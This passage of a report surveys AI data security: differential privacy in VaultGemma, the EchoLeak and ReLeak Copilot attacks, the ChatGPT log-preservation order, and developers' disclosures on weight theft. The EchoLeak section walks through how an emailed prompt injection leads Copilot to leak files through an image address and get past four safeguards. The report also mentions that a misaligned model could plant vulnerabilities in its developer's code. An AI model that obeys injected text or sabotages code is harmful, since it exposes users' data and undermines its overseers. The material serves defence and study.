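A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

This leads directly to a limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker examines the model and guesses whether the record was in the training data. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker guess yes. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, the chance of a correct yes when the record was there. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate, the chance of a wrong yes when it was not. Therefore

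true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This argument does not depend on how the attacker guesses, so the limit also applies to someone who has the weights and unlimited computing power.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε, or about 7.39, times the false-positive rate. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can therefore identify at most about 7.4% of the records that were in the training data. Tested on 1,000 records that were in the data and 1,000 that were not, the attacker would on average identify no more than 74 of the first group and wrongly name 10 of the second. If the second group had 99,000 records, the attacker would wrongly name about 990, and at most about 7% of all the records named would have been in the training data.

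The limit weakens quickly as ε or the false-positive rate rises. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker might identify up to 74% of the records. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so the formula does not rule out identifying every record even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### VaultGemma and the cost in ability

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google applied this method to a whole language model and published the weights. Google trained the model, which has 1 billion weights, on the same mixture of data as its earlier Gemma 2 models. The guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion). Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, because the noise does less damage when it is spread over many sequences.

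Google then tested the model on about a million samples of its training text and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. However, differential privacy also made the model less capable.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
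| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. Still, the drop on TriviaQA is expected, because many facts appear in only a few documents, and training that limits the effect of each document makes such facts harder to learn.

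*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, was less accurate than Gemma 3 1B. When the models wrote about topics in AI, their average factual accuracy scores were 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%. A developer who reduces the risk of leaking private text this way may therefore increase the risk of giving customers false information.

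That research, from September 2026, still used VaultGemma as its privately trained model. Other recent work applies differential privacy only during fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, fine-tunes an existing code-completion model on private code. Doing so should reduce the model's ability much less than training it privately from the start, because the model has already learned most of what it knows. But the guarantee covers only the private code. The model still contains anything it memorised earlier, and a customer who hears that it is "private" may not realise this.

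### What the limit does not cover

The guarantee protects one record at a time, so it weakens when the same text appears in several. For k copies, the formula's ε is multiplied by k. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate could identify up to about 55% of texts that appear twice. For texts that appear three times, the formula gives practically no protection. Google says its mixture could include a single document up to seven times and its guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The actual leakage may be much smaller, since this is a worst case and Google's own test found no memorisation. Removing duplicates before training would make the formal guarantee more meaningful.

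A developer can also choose the wrong unit to protect. VaultGemma protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. A person's medical history might fill fifty such sequences. The guarantee would apply to each sequence separately, and the guarantee for the person as a whole would be much weaker. The unit should be everything one person contributed if the aim is to protect people, or everything from one company if the aim is to protect that company's secrets. Larger units need more noise or more data. Deciding whose data a web page is can also be hard, because one page can mention dozens of people.

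The limit also depends on the developer having kept the private data out of every other part of the process. VaultGemma reuses a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) that Google had built without differential privacy. The formal guarantee does not cover the tokenizer's vocabulary, although a vocabulary reveals far less than a model's weights.

Differential privacy limits only what the trained model reveals. Someone who copies the training files, for example by breaching a data supplier such as Mercor, has the text itself, however small ε was. Differential privacy in training also does not protect prompts, uploaded files and other text that people give the model afterward.

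## Customers' data in AI services: EchoLeak and the order to keep ChatGPT logs

An organisation that gives its emails, files and questions to an AI service relies on the provider's software to keep outsiders away from them, and on the provider's promises about how long it will store them. Both proved unreliable in 2025. Researchers showed that one email could make Microsoft's assistant leak a company's files, and a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it had told users it would delete.

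### How an email could empty a mailbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, and a language model writes an answer using whatever seems relevant. Outsiders can't ask a company's Copilot questions, but they can send employees emails that Copilot may later retrieve and pass to the model.

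That makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the data would have moved in this case:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions to find sensitive information and put it into a web address.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
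3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's web address contains the private information.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context at the time, including earlier messages in the conversation and any files it had fetched. It worked only if Copilot retrieved the email, but the researchers who found the flaw also found ways to make that more likely.

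The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the underlying combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the leak. But customers buy an office assistant largely for the first two, and the third is found in features that don't seem to send data, such as showing a picture.

### Four safeguards in a row

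Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. The discoverers' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), lists four safeguards that the attack got past.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block hostile instructions before the model reads them | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
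| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | It recognised only some ways of writing a link |
| List of approved image sources | Keep the browser from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft service on the list would pass requests on to outside servers |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

The last three failures were ordinary software mistakes that Microsoft could correct. The first is harder to fix because companies email each other genuine requests to gather documents, and a classifier that blocked every such message would make the assistant useless for much of its work.

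Having four safeguards also gave less protection than it might seem, because anyone can buy a Copilot subscription, test emails on it, and adjust the wording until they get past each safeguard in turn. The victim's systems would then receive only the finished attack.

### Disclosure, repair and the question of harm

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database.

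Microsoft and Aim knew of the flaw for about four months before customers did. Ravia knew of no administrator's setting or change in behaviour that would have prevented the attack, so customers could have protected themselves only by stopping their use of Copilot. Telling them sooner would therefore have helped attackers more than customers.

There is no sign that anyone was harmed. Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft ran the servers involved, so it was in the best position to know, but it also had an interest in giving a reassuring answer. Customers can't easily check for themselves. They could search old mail for messages like the researchers' demonstration, but a real attacker would have worded the email differently, and the leak would have looked like a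 broken image to the employee.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first flaw of its kind in a major AI application that needed no particular action by the user. This claim is better supported than Reddy and Gujral's broader one, that EchoLeak was the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a working product. EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victim, and Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

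### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published a pessimistic assessment by David C, one of its technical directors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token regardless of who wrote the earlier ones.

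David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way the database attack can be. He describes language models as "inherently confusable" and tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes. If an organisation can't tolerate that risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

The NCSC is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a request without limit. Red Hat's engineering blog post *Beyond guardrails* adds that a filter using a smaller model than the assistant will miss instructions that only the larger model can decode, while a filter as capable as the assistant makes every request slower and more expensive. Tests support this scepticism. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and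 colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their method to each. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

People who build structural defences accept much of this but are more hopeful. They argue that even if the model can't be made to ignore hostile text, ordinary software around it can limit what that text can cause. David C himself recommends this approach and points to CaMeL, an early design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025). It uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the emails and documents but can't use any tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of text came from, and checks a set of rules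 before sending anything out.

If a rule had barred text in internal files from being put into outside web addresses, an email like the EchoLeak one could still have spoiled Copilot's summary but could not have sent the files out. This kind of protection makes a system somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without protection. Someone also has to write the rules, and employees will get into the habit of clicking yes if a rule repeatedly requires their permission.

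A simpler principle is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so an assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger. David C credits this idea to an exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. Following this principle would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent Copilot from answering a supplier's email using the company's own files, and such tasks are a large part of what people want from it.

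The NCSC and the designers disagree less than they seem to. The NCSC's claim is about whether a model can be tricked, while the designers guarantee limits on what it can do once tricked, and only for the routes out of the system that they thought to write rules for.

### Copilot again in 2026

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more ways to steal data through Copilot with an unopened email. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, so these discoveries came from the same research team as EchoLeak. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three.

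| Route out of Copilot | What carried the data | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot runs | A program in a supposedly sealed environment contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
| Files that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background processing followed a link in a new document | 11 November 2026 |
| Images in answers | Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image from an address containing the data | 15 November 2026 |

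Cato had reported all three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw, which it rated critical, in four to seven weeks and the other two in 12 to 16 weeks. Cato said it knew of no affected customers, but this is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak because Cato can't see Microsoft's logs.

The image route closely resembles the 2025 attack, but uses Bing as the intermediary. The other two routes used Copilot's ability to write files and run code. Microsoft could fix each route once somebody pointed it out, but the assistant still could not reliably tell a stranger's text from its user's instructions. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". They work for a company that sells AI security products, which gives them a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but three working attacks are good evidence for their view.

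In August, the security company Varonis described another leak, CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws exploited through malicious web addresses and false entries planted in the assistant's long-term memory (TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). Microsoft fixed these flaws on its servers as well. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, a notice about another 2026 flaw, states that the company has already fully mitigated the problem and that customers don't need to do anything. Server-side repair helps customers because none are left running the old version. But they usually learn of a risk only after the provider has removed it, and they cannot independently confirm the fix.

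### The order to keep deleted conversations

The second case involved a court order, not an attacker. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles and alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce them word for word. The Times and other news publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) noted with alarm that this included temporary chats and the answers sent to paying customers' own software, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

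OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out which users the order affected and what the company had promised each group.

| Service | Did the order cover it? | OpenAI's ordinary promise |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT Team | Yes | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless the law requires keeping them |
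| API (access for customers' own software) | Yes | Removes logs after 30 days, unless the law requires keeping them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless the law requires keeping them |
| API with zero data retention | No | Never stores the prompts or answers |

The two groups were exempt for different reasons. Enterprise customers had much the same promise as Team customers, with the same legal exception, but the judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order excluded them. Another judge could decide differently in another case. Customers with zero retention were exempt because there was no stored data to preserve.

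OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments, and appealed. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he suggested OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process, and that this was such a process. The terms did contain this exception, though probably few people who pressed "delete" had it in mind.

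The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except conversations that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving output for accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

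OpenAI described the remaining store as data from April to September 2025. It presumably begins in April because chats deleted in mid-April were still awaiting removal when the order arrived in May. Normally the company would hold at most 30 days' worth of deleted chats, but by the end of September it held about 166 days' worth. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the store. This was sensible, but a hacker or dishonest insider who got past the restriction would have found conversations that would normally have been erased by then.

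### What the court ordered OpenAI to hand over

The order to preserve chats did not require OpenAI to disclose them. In October 2025 OpenAI said that the preserved chats would not go to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". The publishers won access to conversations through a separate dispute.

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI has said these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so they were separate from the deleted chats it set aside in 2025. Wang refused to reconsider in early December, saying OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure put users' privacy at risk (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). OpenAI objected again in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), calling the conversations private and citing a well-known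 law review article on how often anonymisation fails.

Stein upheld the order in early January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports the three safeguards Wang had considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million chat logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting the parties' use of the material. These safeguards are substantial, but removing names and account numbers is easier than removing everything that identifies a person. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter about a dispute at a small company may identify everyone involved without naming them.

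In a larger order on 9 March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop its models reproducing copyrighted books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered these conversations and that the two sides still had to negotiate the privacy safeguards. The discovery might reasonably worry customers more than the order, because a provider that can overlook 88 million conversations in its own systems may not always know what it has deleted.

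None of this was theft, since a court weighed the publishers' need for evidence against users' privacy, OpenAI had several chances to argue its case, and rules limit what the recipients can do with the logs. Courts have good reason to preserve evidence, because otherwise a company could destroy material that might be used against it by promising its users quick deletion.

For the customer, the result still resembles a failed control, because information it expected to be deleted was kept. The customer was not a party to the lawsuit, did nothing to provoke it, and could not have prevented the order by choosing a provider with better security. OpenAI fought the order and lost. A promise to delete data therefore reduces what a future thief or litigant can find, but a court can override it.

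### What a customer can buy, impose and check

The two cases call for different safeguards, and few measures help with both.

| Safeguard | Against an attack like EchoLeak | Against an order like that of May 2025 | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention terms | No effect on files in the customer's own systems | Leave nothing to preserve | Which services its software calls, but not what the provider stores |
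| Data-processing agreement | Settles duties and liability | Gives way to the court | The wording, and whatever an audit covers |
| Narrower permissions | Reduce what one email can reach | Little effect | Nearly everything |
| Blocked outgoing links | Help if the block covers the route used | No effect | Its own network, but not the provider's |
| Keeping data out | Removes the risk for that data | Removes the risk for that data | Its official systems, but not everything employees paste |

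Zero retention was the most effective safeguard in the ChatGPT case because it keeps data from being stored, rather than promising how stored data will be handled. But OpenAI offers it only for certain uses of its API, under a separate amendment. Even a customer that has signed the amendment may have requests stored if one of its programmers sends them through an ineligible part of the service. The customer can check for this by reviewing its own code, but it has to rely on the provider or an auditor to confirm that the provider writes nothing to disk.

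Keeping no logs also has a drawback for security. David C advises organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs, because an attacker's failed attempts may give warning of a later success. A court can demand those logs. A customer that asks the provider to keep nothing can store its own logs and decide how long to keep them, but it must then protect them and answer any court order.

European law requires a contract, called a data-processing agreement, when one organisation handles personal data for another. It obliges the supplier to follow the customer's instructions, keep the data secure, allow audits and delete or return everything at the end. It is worth having because it gives the customer someone to hold responsible, but it could not stop an American court from ordering OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs. When asked in June 2025 whether the order violated European privacy law, OpenAI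 answered that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet the company's own standards. Conversations from Europe stayed in the preserved store until the agreement reached that autumn released them.

Narrower permissions are probably more useful. Copilot can read whatever its user can read, so old sharing mistakes add to what an attacker can reach. Suppose that 250 of a company's 1,000 employees can open the salary file because someone once shared the wrong folder. An attacker who sends the same email to everyone has 250 chances of finding the file. If only three payroll staff can open it, the attacker has three chances. The attack is just as likely to succeed against any one person, but it is much less likely to expose the salary file. An administrator can verify the change in minutes by logging in as an ordinary employee and asking Copilot about salaries.

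The customer can also limit what the assistant reads. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Excluding outside email removes the attacker's easiest way in, but it also means the assistant can't use emails from clients and suppliers. A firm could accept that for its legal or research staff but not for its sales team. Hostile text can still arrive in a shared document or a forwarded message.

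Of the available remedies, blocking outgoing links is the easiest to overrate. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted a Microsoft address, which a company that uses Microsoft's software can hardly block. In two of the three 2026 attacks, the data left from Microsoft's own servers without crossing the customer's network, so the customer's firewall couldn't stop it. The provider therefore has to block such links in its own system, where the customer can test the rule only from outside.

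Keeping data out is the only one of these measures that works fully against both an attacker and a court. It is practical for a small amount of very sensitive material, such as merger plans or informants' identities, but much less so for everyday documents, because the assistant is useful only for what it can read. The organisation also has to make sure the approved tools are good enough for the remaining work, because an employee who finds them too restrictive can paste the merger plan into a personal ChatGPT account. In the summer of 2025, the preservation order would have covered that chat.

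## What AI developers disclose about the risk they leave

Microsoft's and OpenAI's customers learned about the gaps in their protection only after a researcher or a judge had exposed them. AI developers do give some information in advance about one risk, the theft of their own models. A useful disclosure would cover which attackers might succeed, by what method, how likely that is and the evidence for that estimate. The safety policies developers had published by the end of 2025 rarely covered more than two of these points, and none gave a figure for the chance of theft.

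### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic (2023) set out its rules in a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised seven times. Up to 2025, the policy gave each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. ASL-2 was meant to protect against opportunistic theft. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was meant to protect against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

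Anthropic's policy was unusually clear about which attackers its security standard covered. The company aimed to be "highly protected" against criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and others, including state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, nor about ten other groups with similar resources.

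Anthropic's reason was that testing should confirm the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. This is plausible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons programme gains little from a model that can help an amateur. But a state could also use a stolen model to find flaws in other countries' software, or give it to a domestic company that would otherwise have to pay to train its own.

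On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic widened its security policy's exclusion of insiders. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those not working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it in a footnote. Its reason for excluding states does not apply to insiders who aren't working for one, because a disgruntled employee could sell the weights to the criminals that ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

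The policy counted insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The ASL-3 standard might therefore not cover theft by an engineer in Linwei Ding's position who worked with weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders with real access, so anyone who assumes that ASL-3 and SL3 are equivalent will expect too much of ASL-3.

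Readers of the policy also disagreed about whether "insiders" included staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. One critic estimated that the narrow reading excluded 50 to 100 people and the broad one 2,000 to 3,000. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be under 1% for 75 people and about 22% for 2,500.

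| Version | Date | What it changed about theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised that ASL-3 would include some defence against states |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and added a roadmap of goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let Anthropic's oversight trust request outside reviews of the risk reports |

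Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite partly by saying that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, citing RAND's judgement that robust protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. The new risk reports are supposed to quantify the risk from all its deployed models, which could give readers more information than a safety level did. However, goals on a roadmap are weaker commitments than requirements. States remain largely excluded, since Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still described its security programme as aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

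Anthropic lists every version on its website and marks the changes in most of the smaller revisions, so outsiders can trace how the exclusions grew. Some other developers make such changes harder to trace.

### What other developers commit to

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary.

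The most systematic comparison comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

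The table shows what five of the frameworks said about theft at the time of the study, in December 2025.

| Developer | Attacker | Protective measures | Evidence that they are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named for ASL-3, with exclusions; no target for ASL-4 | Detailed for ASL-2, general for ASL-3 | Some testing, and planned independent audits |
| Google DeepMind | Implied by RAND's security levels | Refers to RAND's levels | Some testing |
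| OpenAI | No statement of how much protection is enough | Detailed for "High" capability, not for "Critical" | Some testing, and independent audits for "High" |
| Meta | Says who may have access, not whom it must keep out | Very little | Little or none |
| xAI | A motivated non-state actor | No detail | None |

No company described step by step how a thief might reach its model weights. Only xAI's framework included a detailed sequence of this kind, and it covered how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. On theft, xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but did not explain what they were.

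The companies also gave little evidence that their measures were sufficient. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders check their security, and each scored just 25% for it.

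The scores measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does. A company with excellent security and a one-sentence policy would score close to zero. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they checked only whether commitments existed, not how good they were.

A company can score highly for a security target that nobody can meet. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for stating its security target, the highest of the 12. Its framework calls for security that makes it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored group, could obtain the weights. In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could yet achieve this level of security against the most capable states. Anthropic scored below 50% on the same criterion, partly because it had set no target for ASL-4, although its statement about ASL-3 was more realistic.

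None of the 12 companies was Chinese. Zhipu promised to publish a framework when it signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but it had not done so. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, but they still have unreleased models, training methods and customers' data to protect.

### Google's case for waiting

Google DeepMind recommends its security levels to the whole industry. It argues that they will protect society effectively only if other developers also adopt them, and its own adoption may depend on whether they do. Strong security is expensive and slows research, and it brings little public benefit if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a competitor with weaker defences.

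The strength of this argument depends on how weak the other developers' defences are. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and a state tries to steal from all of them. The percentages below are invented and assume the three attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of theft from each developer | Chance that the state gets at least one model | If one developer halves its own risk | If all three halve their risk |
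|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 42.4% | 27.1% |

In the first row, one developer's effort makes almost no difference unless the others join in. In the second, it lowers the total by 6.4 percentage points, nearly a third of the reduction all three achieve together. Google's argument is therefore strongest for the most capable states, which might well succeed against any developer, and much weaker for criminals.

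The argument also depends on the models being interchangeable. If one developer's model is well ahead of the others, a thief cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Even when the models are similar, the owner's shareholders still lose if someone steals its model, regardless of whether the thief could have stolen a competitor's instead.

Another objection is that if every developer uses the same reasoning, none of them will act. Other companies have similar clauses. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI also allowed itself to consider competitors' practices. The study warns that such clauses could let standards weaken across the industry.

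Google is right that a common standard would achieve more than developers acting alone. But that is a better reason to support a legal requirement than to wait, and a developer that acts first shows the others what is possible.

### What the law makes developers report

Two laws now require developers to write down some of what they used to disclose voluntarily, and companies that sell shares to the American public have further duties.

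| Disclosure | Must it name attackers? | Must the developer report a theft of weights? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | No | No | Damage to reputation |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if the theft results in death or injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, within five days | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
| US securities filings | No | Yes, if it matters to investors | Action by investors or the regulator |

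SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest measures.

The law also fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the largest companies. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

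Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. The state might therefore learn of the theft only after someone had used the model to cause harm, when it would be too late to prepare.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to set a security goal that specifies which attackers their measures are supposed to stop, which OpenAI's framework did not do. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

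Developers submit the full EU framework, the most specific of these disclosures, to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. It is one of the hardest for customers to see, because the public is entitled to a summary at most, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before first selling shares to the American public, on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors, which describe what could reduce the value of the shares, take up 93 of the document's 335 pages. The equivalent section for SpaceX, which owns xAI, was 38 pages long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length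 of Meta's when Meta went public.

The length of a risk disclosure is not good evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If the shares fall, investors may sue over a risk the company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Mowshowitz describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate, but adds that some parts still matter.

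Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) also reports a training delay of more than a month.

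The delay shows that Anthropic thought its existing protection was not good enough for the next model and gave up time to improve it. A safety policy normally states only what protection a model should have. The delay also shows that a developer will sometimes put security ahead of speed without waiting for the rest of the industry, though Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors. The EconoTimes account does not identify the attackers Anthropic had in mind or the weakness it was fixing.

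Anthropic announced a second delay on 30 November, for a different reason. It held back a new model for six weeks because people might misuse it or it might take unauthorised actions such as hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CyberScoop describes a delay to the model's release, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to its training. Neither article gives theft as the reason.

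The registration statement also describes how Anthropic's own models could weaken its security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code, and that a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. A thief could then exploit those vulnerabilities. The passages Nolan quotes give no estimate of how likely this is.

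The State of AI argues that these warnings deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because the company is legally liable for them. Liability does make false statements more costly. American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by calling a risk hypothetical when it has already happened, so the word "could" in a risk factor is some evidence that the company knew of no major loss of that kind. But liability does not encourage a company to estimate a risk, and Anthropic's 2025 safety policy is still more informative about which attackers might get in.

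Listing its shares may matter more for what Anthropic must disclose afterwards. A rule that the US securities regulator adopted in 2023 requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly qualify. The company could delay disclosure only if the US Attorney General found that disclosing the theft would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A privately owned developer has no such duty to investors at large.

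### How much to keep secret

Developers have good reason to withhold some security details. If Anthropic published the exact limit on how fast data can leave its servers, a thief could use the formula from Brown and colleagues to work out how many accounts to open and how slowly to copy the weights. A list of its suppliers would help attackers find another target like Mercor. When Anthropic described 17 kinds of planned security control in 2024, it kept the descriptions general to avoid "compromising our defenses".

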